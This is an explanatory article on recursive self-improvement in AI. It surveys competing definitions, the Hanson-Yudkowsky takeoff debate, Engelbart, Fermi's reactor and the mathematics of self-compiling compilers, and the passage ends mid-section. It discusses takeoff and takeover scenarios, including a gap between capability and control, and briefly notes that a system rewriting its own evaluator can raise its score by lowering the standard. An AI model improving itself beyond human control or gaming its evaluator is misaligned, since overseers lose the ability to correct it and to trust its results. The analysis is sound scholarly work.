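# Recursive self-improvement: whether systems that improve their own means of improvement settle or accelerate

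## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also raise its capacity to make further improvements. People discuss it mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). A program that is good at designing programs might design a better version of itself, which might then design a better one still. The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the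 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of Good's argument is stronger than its conclusion that an intelligence explosion would follow. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can presumably build something better than itself. Even this step needs some care, because Good compares the machine with the single cleverest person, whereas machines are built by large communities with decades of shared methods. A machine could outdo every engineer alive without outdoing what all of them know together. For an explosion, each successor must also repeat the feat, and the improvements must not dwindle. Steps worth 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, can go on forever without adding up to more than 20. *The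 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. It argues that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of something else, such as computing power, holds the process back.

The speed of improvement also determines how much warning people would have. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, ranks a stall as the future that would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between AI's capability and the means of controlling it, which widens whenever capability grows faster.

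### Getting better at getting better

Plenty of ordinary software changes itself, but most of it is unrelated to Good's argument. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-modifying software into three levels.

The lowest level is self-modification. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code every time they spread so that detection software won't recognise them. The new code looks different but does the same thing.

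A genetic algorithm is a good example of self-improvement. It keeps a population of candidate settings for some program, scores each one against a fixed measure of fitness, and breeds new candidates from the best. Performance improves, but the breeding procedure stays as the programmer wrote it, and gains become rarer and smaller once the algorithm has found the easy ones.

A recursively self-improving system improves itself, including the procedure it uses to find improvements. Each version should be better than the last at producing the next one. Such a system might replace its algorithm with a completely different one several times. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example and called the concept purely theoretical.

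He also added a stronger condition, saying that theorists expect a true case to escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. That condition should be left out of the definition, because whether improvements keep growing is a question for research. If the definition required it, a system that became better at improving itself five times and then stalled would not count as self-improving.

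Yampolskiy's rule for hardware is more useful. Almost any program performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but he doesn't count buying them as recursive self-improvement, because the program becomes no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory, a design it could build on when it works on the next one. The distinction is a little less clear than he makes it, since extra memory might let a program run a search for improvements that it had no room for before. But having more resources is still different from making better use of the same resources. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answers that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Under Yampolskiy's rule, that counts only if the machine designs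 the equipment.

### Three definitions in use in 2026

The term "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the idea. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in essays from 2001 and 2008, and think he may have coined it. By 2026 the term was appearing in company announcements and newspapers, and it had at least three meanings.

Under the feedback definition, any technology that contributes to its own improvement qualifies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term this way in May 2026, applying it to Anthropic's report of early signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research. But as Cunningham and colleagues remark, almost every technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify. For example, smiths have always used hammers to make hammers.

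The automation definition is much narrower. One month after the Axios article, Anthropic reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and stated that "we are not there yet". *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) likewise describes a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. So two accurate reports, about four weeks apart, described recursive self-improvement as showing early signs at Anthropic and as not yet reached there.

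Cunningham and colleagues prefer to avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their simplest model, this happens when a 1% higher level of technology raises the rate of new discovery by more than 1%. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is much more than Good claimed.

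Automation and acceleration can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as one event. AI systems might do all of the research while progress slows because each discovery takes more work than the last. Or AI tools might raise the growth rate while people still choose every experiment. Naam separates the two in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, taking it as given that AI already helps to improve itself and asking whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress.

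*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Associated Press, Los Angeles Times, September 2026) includes two different definitions of recursive self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, meant AI that designs its successor, which designs the next, and so on, and he said companies were getting closer to it. Thickstun would therefore say that recursive self-improvement of a kind has begun, and Aguirre would say that it has not. Neither disputes that models write code for later models or that people still supervise the work, so this disagreement disappears once both define the term. They also disagree about progress, which evidence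 can settle. Thickstun thought that attempts to have models train new models had so far brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps, while Aguirre thought that such leaps were now much nearer.

### A criterion for a chain of successors

*From Grind to Grasp* by Sunehag (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a way to compare a system with its successor and decide whether the right kind of improvement took place, which none of these definitions does. Sunehag measures the work a system needs for a task, for example in steps of computation, with a fixed limit on outside information. A system that needs less work for the same result has a better grasp of the task, while one that succeeds only by doing a great deal of work gets there by grind. More computing time moves a system further along its existing curve of performance against work, whereas training can give it a different curve.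 This distinction makes the earlier point about purchased memory more clearly.

The task of interest is then the production of a better system. Suppose that system A produces system B. Sunehag speaks of positive recursive gain when two conditions hold:

1. A really did help to produce B, so that a change to some part of A would have changed how B came about.
2. B is better than A at making the next improvement. Either it needs less work for a comparable one, or it can make a larger one with the same work and the same outside information.

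Let w(A, q) be the least work A needs to produce a system better than itself by an amount q. If A produces B, then the same amount of improvement takes less work for B than for A when w(B, q) < w(A, q). Sunehag defines recursive self-improvement as a chain of systems in which this inequality holds between every successor and its producer, with the same measure of improvement and the same rules for counting work throughout.

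To make improvements comparable, Sunehag measures each one from the level of the system that makes it. A target score of 80 is easier for a better system to reach simply because that system starts nearer to it. This doesn't show how hard it will be for the system to gain the next five points above its own level.

Work comes in whole steps, so if an improvement of a given size takes 1,000 steps at first, the number of steps needed can fall at most 999 times. Such a chain can continue longer only if at some point it produces larger improvements or changes how much outside information it may use.

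Sunehag also shows that a program can meet the criterion, though the example is not an intelligence explosion. The program looks up binary words in an unordered catalogue. It sorts the entries into two groups by one bit, then divides again by the next bit, keeping both groups each time. When a later request is for a word in a group that was of no use before, part of the sorting is already done. In every round, two more words can be found within a fixed amount of work, and the round takes less work than the one before. If the first division made in a round is undone, the next round takes just as much work as that one did, so the saving comes from the index that the program built.

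The criterion is harder to apply to large systems. The least possible work is a minimum over every run that a system could make, which nobody can observe for a real language model. One can observe only how much work a particular improvement took. Sunehag also warns against inferring recursive gain from the pace of progress, because progress can speed up when more contributors work in parallel and share their results, even while each comparable advance takes more total work than the last.

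### What the "self" is

Yampolskiy observed that a recursively improving system would probably replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, and wondered what "self" could then refer to. He suggested speaking instead of recursive source-code improvement, in which the system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Successive systems are then connected by their goals rather than their code. This works for a program with an explicit objective but suits a language model less well, because the laboratory that trains a new model also decides again what to train it for.

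Sunehag takes the more practical approach of drawing a boundary around the system and keeping it fixed throughout the comparison. For a language model, the boundary might enclose only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it might also include the scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model. If the scaffold writes a better prompt, the system has improved itself under the wider boundary but received outside help under the narrower one. Similarly, if two programs rewrite each other, a boundary around both makes them a single system that modifies itself, even though neither program modifies itself alone.

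In an AI laboratory, people are also part of the improvement loop. Yampolskiy called a team of human scientists and AI programs a case of indirect recursive improvement, but he hesitated to call it self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves were not enhanced. Sunehag treats researchers and AI agents as parts of the same system and counts human effort separately from machine computation, because one can fall while the other rises.

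The loop is wider still if it includes chips and money. A better model can earn more revenue, which can buy more chips to train the next model; Cunningham and colleagues include a route of this kind in their economic models. Extra hardware therefore comes from outside the loop when the improving system is a program, but it can be part of the loop when the system is a company. The hardware may well make progress faster in calendar time. By Sunehag's criterion, buying it still doesn't count as recursive self-improvement on its own, since a comparable improvement may take as much work as before.

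No boundary around the self-improving system is correct for every purpose, but it is a mistake to move the boundary partway through an argument. For example, someone might credit "the model" with an improvement and then explain it by the company's engineers, data suppliers and new data centre.

### Four cases

Four familiar systems show how far the definitions diverge.

| | Feedback on its own improvement | Full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration | Recursive gain, round after round |
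|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Student learning to study | Yes | Yes, without a teacher | No | Perhaps for a round or two |
| Compiler run on its own code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI laboratory in 2026 | Yes | No | Probably not yet | Depends on whose work one counts |

A system can have feedback without improving itself, as a thermostat does. It measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so its output affects its next input, but its rule for switching never changes.

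A student who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading will spend fewer hours learning both French and chemistry. If improvement is measured by examination marks, this is a recursive gain, because the next comparable rise in marks takes less work. Memorising French vocabulary, by contrast, only improves the student's French. Recursive gains of this kind seldom continue for long, because good study habits are of limited help in finding still better ones.

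Yampolskiy's example, the compiler, is the most instructive of the four. An optimising compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions that run fast, and since a compiler is also a program, someone can run it on itself. To use made-up figures, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The gains stop because a faster compiler makes the same decisions sooner but doesn't make better ones. It can't gain another 20% however long it runs, so it fails Sunehag's criterion, even though the process is fully automated within its one narrow job and needs no human judgement.

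Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. Scribner relays a similar description from an OpenAI employee, in which AI systems run experiments under human direction. In both accounts, AI contributes to its own development without fully automating it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the present loop is below the self-sustaining level, though they think it is strengthening. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way, citing a later assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had about doubled since October 2025 and attributed most of the increase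 to AI. This is strong evidence for recursive self-improvement under the feedback definition, but evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would also have to show that the rate keeps rising with staff and computing power held constant.

### Improvement steps, evaluators and fixed points

In all of these cases, we can write one round of the process, or improvement step, as a function F that takes the present system x to its successor F(x). F is a single pass over its own code for the compiler, which takes minutes, and the whole process of producing the next model for a laboratory.

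Recursive self-improvement also needs an evaluator to determine whether F(x) is better than x. The evaluator may be a mathematical proof, a suite of tests, another model or a person. For the compiler, it is enough to time the program and check that it still gives the right answers. General-purpose systems are harder to judge because, as Yampolskiy notes, a change that helps in one area may do damage in another. A weak evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. Sunehag describes a program that stores the correct answers to every question in its test but gives a wrong answer to some question outside it. The program gets a perfect score but is useless. Sunehag's criterion holds the evaluator fixed because a system that may rewrite its own evaluator can raise its score by lowering the standard.

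Some of the dispute over today's AI concerns this component. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a Korean newspaper report of August 2026, reports the complaint that current systems improve towards goals and tests that people set, and that the industry conflates this with self-directed improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses the same point using a technical paper that treats each improvement loop as a claim that some automatic signal can stand in for human judgement. He doubts that skill at tasks with automatically checkable answers will carry over to the rest of research.

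Writers on this subject use "fixed point" for three different things, and a proof about one does not establish anything about the others. One is a resting point, a system x with F(x) = x, which another round of improvement leaves unchanged. The compiler reaches one after a few passes. A resting point need not be the best possible system, or even a good one, because the process also stops making changes when its search fails to find the next improvement or its evaluator cannot detect it.

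In the theory of computation, a fixed point of a program transformation is a program that behaves exactly as it does after being transformed. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that every mechanical procedure for turning one program into another has such a fixed point. This is true whether the procedure improves programs or changes them arbitrarily, so the theorem cannot be used to determine whether improvement stops.

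The remaining sense is that systems reach a common final design from different starting points. Some theorists claim that all self-improving systems would do this. That is a much stronger claim than saying that each system stops changing, because two students can both stop improving their study habits and keep quite different ones for the rest of their lives.

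## From single tools to networks of tools to systems that change themselves

Smiths made hammers with hammers for thousands of years, and hammers improved slowly. A better hammer speeds up the hammering, but the smith must still heat the iron, judge when it is ready and think of a better shape for the next hammer. If hammering takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a new hammer, a hammer that works twice as fast shortens the whole job by 5%, and one that worked instantly would shorten it by only 10%. The other 90% of the time depends on the other tools in the forge and the smith's skill.

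More of that work can become part of the loop if a whole set of tools improves together, or if the designer improves along with the tools. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued about both possibilities in a series of blog posts in late 2008, starting from the example of an imaginary company.

### UberTool

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the two men's debate about "foom", their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI. In the opening post, Hanson says that one type of tool aids another if people use the first when they improve the second. Some of these relations run in a circle. For example, lathes help to make steam engines, steam engines pump water out of mines, and mines supply the metal for better lathes. Hanson expects tools to improve fastest when the circle is short and each tool helps the next a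 lot. He calls such a burst of progress a storm of mutual improvement. He says storms usually end quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that plans to start a storm of improvement deliberately by spending millions on a set of tools that aid one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements for its own tool developers. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will expand suddenly and "take over the world". Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that the innovation would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set the standard too low.

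Hanson was thinking of people who worry that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, will improve itself in private until it overtakes everybody else. He asked why their worry was reasonable if UberTool's business plan was not.

### Engelbart's programme

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, came closest to trying the plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He wanted to improve trained people together with their equipment, language and working methods. He expected an improvement in any of these to trigger a chain of matching improvements in the others. For instance, if an architect could move walls on a screen, new ways of sketching would follow, and these would show what the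 next screen should do.

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers and gave nine reasons. Some were practical, such as that a programmer can do realistic work alone and that a finished program can be judged by whether it works. The ninth reason, the most important here, was that researchers who build computer aids write programs themselves, so every aid to programming would help them build the next one. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

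Engelbart proposed a group of four to six people whose job would be to get better at that job. They would build quick, rough improvements first and use them to tackle harder ones. He expected real progress to be easy to see, because the group would design and build working programs faster than before. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, he thought the researchers should bring in more careful scientific methods.

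In a second phase, one team would make tools for its own use and for another team, which would turn them into practical systems for the outside world. Engelbart described the first team as "lifting itself by the bootstraps". Outside users would receive problem-solving tools and a toolmaker's kit for extending the system to suit their work. Anthropic similarly builds with its own tool, using Claude to write most of its merged code, but Claude also does much of the programmer's work.

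Engelbart wrote a fictional demonstration to convey what such a system might be like. Its narrator says that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. Engelbart offered no measurement to support that figure.

Engelbart's team later built much of what he had described. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet as Hanson observes, the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few missing insights held the team back, and thinks that seeing modern software would have made little difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

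This is only one case, and Hanson gives no measurements of the team's output. The team also lost its funding, so we can't tell how much further its loop would have gone. But Engelbart had a head start of many years and a set of tools that the rest of the world later adopted, and he had expected the loop to produce obvious gains early on.

### Sets that produce their own parts

Engelbart's loop relies mostly on people, but a proposal by Nivel and colleagues, which Yampolskiy summarises, leaves them out. It treats self-improving software as an autocatalytic set, a collection in which each member can be created by other members. A might produce B, B produce C, and C produce A, so the set can maintain and update itself without any component having to copy itself. Nivel and colleagues want the system to be able to analyse and rewrite its own structure, free from its designers' influence. They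 call its autonomy bounded if it cannot rewrite some of its components.

Producing something is a stronger relation than helping to produce it. Engelbart's mouse helped people write new programs, but it couldn't write one itself. An autocatalytic set, by contrast, makes its own parts without an outside engineer.

A set of tools that replaces its own components need not improve. It could keep replacing each component with an identical copy and so remain at a resting point. To improve, it must sometimes produce a better component and have an evaluator that can identify it as better. Yampolskiy also cites Nivel and Thorisson, who hold that a self-programming system must test its changes by experiment because proving every change correct is impractical.

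The mathematician John von Neumann thought there was a threshold for machines that build other machines. Below a critical size, he wrote, the process deteriorates. Above it, the process can become explosive, with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. According to *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), von Neumann's search for machines that could cross this threshold led him to study self-replication.

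### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, separates several ways in which one improvement can bring about more.

In a cascade, one development leads to another, which may be quite different in kind. Farming kept people in one place and followed a yearly cycle, which led to repeated trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, where a person could spend a lifetime on one subject. Yudkowsky suspects that this specialisation did more for the accumulation of knowledge than the hundredfold increase in population did.

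A cascade can look like a sudden jump even when the effort behind it stays constant. Yudkowsky guesses that something similar separated humans from chimpanzees. In his account, one useful change kept leading to another among our ancestors, though natural selection didn't speed up. He admits that he can't speak with authority about this and that it is only one example. He also thinks it is very difficult to predict what will cascade, which makes the idea less useful for forecasting.

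A cycle is a very regular cascade in which the output of a repeatable process becomes its next input. One example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists led by Enrico Fermi built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

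On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, Fermi's team began to withdraw the control rods, which absorb neutrons. They pulled the last rod out a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon they drew it out another twelve inches. This time the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes during the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run.

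The multiplication factor was 1.0006, so each round of splitting was 0.06% larger than the last, and the reaction took about 1,155 rounds to double. Since a doubling took two minutes, a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Fourteen doublings multiplied the intensity roughly 16,000 times. At a factor of 0.9994, the reaction could not have sustained itself. Yudkowsky's point is that a process can repeat the same small step throughout and still behave very differently after a slight change in its conditions, as this one did between 56 layers and 57.

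Yudkowsky calls the analogy with self-improving AI inexact. One split atom is much like another, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. A programmer who has replaced a slow sorting routine with a fast one must find something else to improve. Still, Yudkowsky thinks that if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, one could ask what the average multiplication factor was.

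That average might not stay constant, though. The uranium hardly changed in 28 minutes, so k stayed where Fermi had set it. But programmers tend to find the easy improvements first, which would lower the average over time, while an unexpected discovery could raise it again. A value measured over the first ten improvements might be a poor predictor of the next ten.

Commenters on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* also noticed that the story could favour either side. Fermi knew about the 57th layer because he had a powerful model, and one commenter thought Hanson most resembled him in the debate because Hanson had a theory of economic growth. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through several historical events, whereas Fermi had described a mechanism and confirmed its predictions, but granted that Yudkowsky had no such model either. The pile example makes a threshold for AI plausible,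 but it can't be used to work out where that threshold lies.

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. To illustrate life without insight, he imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything they meet, so they never evolve general addition, which would make all the special cases unnecessary.

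One insight can lead to another, but insights don't form cycles that can be repeated for further gains. For example, repeating what Newton did would not produce a new calculus that is twice as powerful.

### Changing the designer

The next term on Yudkowsky's list is recursion, in which a system redesigns the part of itself that does the designing. His example is a mind that redesigns its own workings. In the Chicago pile, the neutrons multiplied but the way they split atoms stayed the same, so the process was not recursive.

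People learn, practise, and use discoveries to make more discoveries, but nobody has redesigned the human brain, which is much as it was ten thousand years ago. Yudkowsky explained recursion with examples and a diagram, and one reader asked whether a mathematical definition existed. Sunehag's criterion, published 18 years later, is one way to make the idea precise.

Yudkowsky also used this distinction to answer Hanson's question about Engelbart. A computer mouse, he wrote, "isn't recursive enough". It helps people with some tasks, a few of which involve building computers, but it doesn't design a better mouse. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, the outcome might have been different. Yudkowsky pictured the causes of progress as a tree in which changes nearer the root have larger effects because more depends on them.

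He used invented figures to show how the benefit could be smaller than expected. Suppose Engelbart thought his system would make writers 20% more productive by replacing their typewriters. If he had overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, the real gain would be 2%. The hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and cutting and pasting hardly helps with that or with inventing better computer systems.

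Another problem for a private company is that most of its technology comes from outside. If UberTool produces only 1% of the progress it depends on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky also imagined a 50% boost that led to a 10% boost and then a 1% boost. Together these would make the company about 67% more productive, which is of little use against a world with a thousand times as many brains. He therefore agreed with Hanson that UberTool would have failed. In his view, a concentrated takeoff has to bring as much of the work that drives it as possible inside the self-improvement loop.

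Yudkowsky had suggested that computers gave people an advantage of perhaps 10%. Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the improvement people could reinvest in making still better tools. This is the right quantity to ask about, but he had not measured it, and the 10% was a guess that he called generous.

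The loop also looks stronger if we treat the whole computer industry as one system. Engineers could not design a modern chip, with its billions of transistors, without existing chips. Yudkowsky accepted that computer mice had, in one sense, taken over the world. Their spread was part of a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth.

Hanson pointed out that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously could not. Writing, for example, lets people correct a law or a proof line by line. Each newly changeable thing creates more ways to improve everything else, yet changes in the growth rate have been very rare. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture instead of applying it to all of these innovations.

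Hanson has the better case on the definition. If writing makes people better at finding further improvements, it is part of a recursively improving process, even if nobody's brain has changed. Yudkowsky's best argument is that all the growth economists have measured took place while the design of the human brain stayed nearly fixed, so their figures don't show what would happen if the designer improved too. But for the same reason, he has no historical figure for how large the effect would be.

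Access to its own procedures is also not enough to make a system take off. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify even its rules for modifying rules, but it still stopped improving. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight.

Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed on what the extra ingredient was. Yudkowsky listed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its resources, among the factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead. He credited it with much of the difference between the human brain's success and Engelbart's failure. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with tools do. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, put the issue in terms closer to an economist's, as one of returns on cognitive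 reinvestment. These returns are the additional thinking ability that a system, whether a mouse or a redesigned mind, gets by using its present ability to improve itself.

### Improving alone or trading

J. Storrs Hall, who works on nanotechnology, doubted that a system should try to do all of this work itself. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) quotes his complaint that many scenarios of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they seem to give the AI superhuman abilities at the start in order to explain how it acquires them. Hall argued that a young AI would do better to specialise in what it does best and trade for whatever else it needs than to improve its hardware and software by itself.

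Suppose an AI could design and build a faster chip in ten months, or earn enough in two months of writing software to buy one just as good. Buying the chip would leave it eight months to improve its own software. The chip company's many other customers also help pay for its next chip, so an AI working alone would have to keep up with a whole industry. This fits Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart's small team did not pull ahead.

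If Hall is right, a self-improving AI would be unlikely to improve much faster than everyone else. Its progress would depend on its suppliers' progress, and its spending would make them richer. Others could also buy what it sold and use it to improve their own products.

One reply is that the trading would not last. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* describes artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broad human-like abilities, that at first buy from people whatever they can't make. They might buy computers until they had the knowledge and resources to build better ones. In time they would absorb all human technology and trade only among themselves.

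This answers part of Hall's argument. In this scenario, the AGIs would eventually stop needing human suppliers, but AGIs that trade with one another would still be specialists who gain from exchange. The scenario also has no timescale. If the AGIs must rediscover thousands of small insights before they can run a chip factory, they could trade with humans for a long time.

Yudkowsky's discussion of UberTool suggests another reply. He allowed that the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the world's intellectual labour. Such a mind would have less reason to buy from specialists, since it could do their work itself.

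A year before the debate, Hall himself had made an argument that supports this reply. He wrote that an individual scientist has a slow and probably limited memory, grows old and dies, while the scientific community has no apparent limit on what it can learn. He concluded that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. Such a machine would contain its own specialists, but to an outsider it would look like a single system improving alone.

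Hall also extrapolated from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, to estimate that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could then produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. That would remove much of its need to buy other people's thinking, but it would help less with physical work, because faster thinking wouldn't speed up a chip factory by the same amount.

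## When repeated improvement settles and when it runs away

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how strongly improvements feed back into further improvement, and some simple mathematics shows why the strength matters so much. Let the number x measure how good a system is, for example how fast a compiler runs, and write x(n) for its value after n rounds. The improvement step F then gives the next value:

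x(n+1) = F(x(n))

One number is a crude description of any system, but it is enough to separate processes that settle from processes that run away.

### Resting points and slopes

If F(x) = 6 + 0.5x, the resting point, where F(x) = x, is 12, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. A system that starts at 20 moves to 16, 14, 13 and 12.5, while one that starts at 4 moves to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5. The distance from 12 halves in every round because F has a slope of 0.5, so changing the input by 1 changes the output by 0.5.

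The function F(x) = 1.5x − 6 also has its resting point at 12, but its slope is 1.5. A system that starts at 13 moves to 13.5, 14.25 and 15.375, and one that starts at 11 moves to 10.5, 9.75 and 8.625. A system at exactly 12 would stay there, but after even the smallest disturbance it would keep moving farther away.

If F is curved, the same rule holds close to a resting point. A system a small distance d from it will be about s × d away one round later, where s is the slope at the resting point. After n rounds the distance is about s^n × d, which shrinks towards zero if s is between −1 and 1. A negative slope makes the system jump from one side of the resting point to the other each round. If the slope is below −1, the system may never settle. For instance, a program might delete a stored table to save memory in one round, restore it to save time in the next, and keep alternating.

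A curved F can have more than one resting point. F(x) = x² has one at 0, where the slope is 0, and another at 1, where the slope is 2. A system that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 on its way to 0, but one that starts at 1.1 climbs to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59 and keeps growing. The resting point at 1 is a threshold like the one von Neumann imagined for machines that build machines.

The slope is also the gain, k. If one round raises x by a small amount d, the next raises it by about k × d, the one after by k² × d, and so on. With k below 1, these increases add up to d/(1 − k). An initial improvement of 1 point eventually grows to a total of 2 points if k is 0.5, 10 points if k is 0.9 and 100 points if k is 0.99. So a process with a gain below 1 can still improve a great deal before it settles.

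### A compiler applied to itself

An optimising compiler is allowed to change how fast a program runs but not what it computes. Suppose an old compiler compiles the source code of a new one, producing a working compiler, A. A then compiles the same source code to produce B, and B compiles it again to produce C. B will probably run faster than A, because the new compiler optimises better than the old one. But A and B were compiled from the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Given the new compiler's source code, A produced B and B produced C, so B and C are identical and further rounds would change nothing.

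Programmers use this fact to test real compilers. GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally builds itself three times. According to the *Makefile Targets* page of its manual, the last two builds should match no matter how the compiler itself was compiled, and a command checks that they do.

In *bootstrap4 with 2.95.3*, a message to a GCC mailing list, Jarc (2002) described a failure of this test. He had used GCC 3.1.1 to build the older 2.95.3, and three of the compiled files differed. He installed the result anyway and used it to build 2.95.3 again. This time the files matched, so he suspected that 3.1.1 had miscompiled the older version. If he was right, the starting compiler had put an error into A, and a few more rounds of compilation removed it. The process returned to its resting point after a disturbance, as it should when the slope there is small.

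Yudkowsky pointed out an exception. A compiler might search through so many possible optimisations that it runs out of time and has to use whatever it has found so far. A faster copy of the same compiler would then find more, and its output would differ. Let x be the compiler's speed, with 1 for the unoptimised version. Suppose that a search at speed 1 finds optimisations worth 20%, and that a compiler running x times as fast finds x times as much. Every round starts again from the unoptimised source code, so

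x(n+1) = 1 + 0.2x(n)

The compiler's speed rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 and 1.2496, approaching the solution of x = 1 + 0.2x, which is 1.25. Yudkowsky gives the same figures as total speedups of 20%, 24% and 24.8% after the first three rounds, with a limit of 25%.

With 1.2 in place of 0.2, the equation x = 1 + 1.2x has the solution x = −5. A compiler can't run at a negative speed, so there is no resting point for it to reach. Starting from 1, the speed goes to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44, with each increase 20% larger than the last. After 20 rounds it is about 225.

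Yudkowsky called it unrealistic to assume that twice the search finds twice the improvement. Suppose instead that the benefit grows with the square root of the speed, so that x(n+1) = 1 + 1.2√x(n). The first round still takes the compiler from 1 to 2.2, but the next three reach only 2.78, 3.00 and 3.08, and the speed settles at about 3.12. Measuring only the first round would not distinguish this compiler from the one that runs away.

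For Yampolskiy's compiler, the drop from 20% to 3% is a gain of 0.15, and if that gain stayed the same, the steps would add up to about 23.5%. These invented figures apparently come from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. His paper *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it depends on constant interaction with the outside world.

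Yampolskiy presents the compiler as an example of a general law that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they can't escape. This is mathematically wrong, because the compiler with a gain of 1.2 has positive feedback but no attractor. One can argue that no real system keeps a gain like that, as the square-root version did not, but this has to be shown separately for each kind of system.

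### Programs that specialise programs

Applying a program to itself sometimes produces new results for a few rounds, after which no new ones appear. A specialiser is a program that takes another program and part of that program's input, and returns a version adapted to that part. For example, if it is given a program that raises x to the power n, and told that n is 3, it might return a program that computes x × x × x. The new program gives the same answers as the original does when n is 3, but without counting to n.

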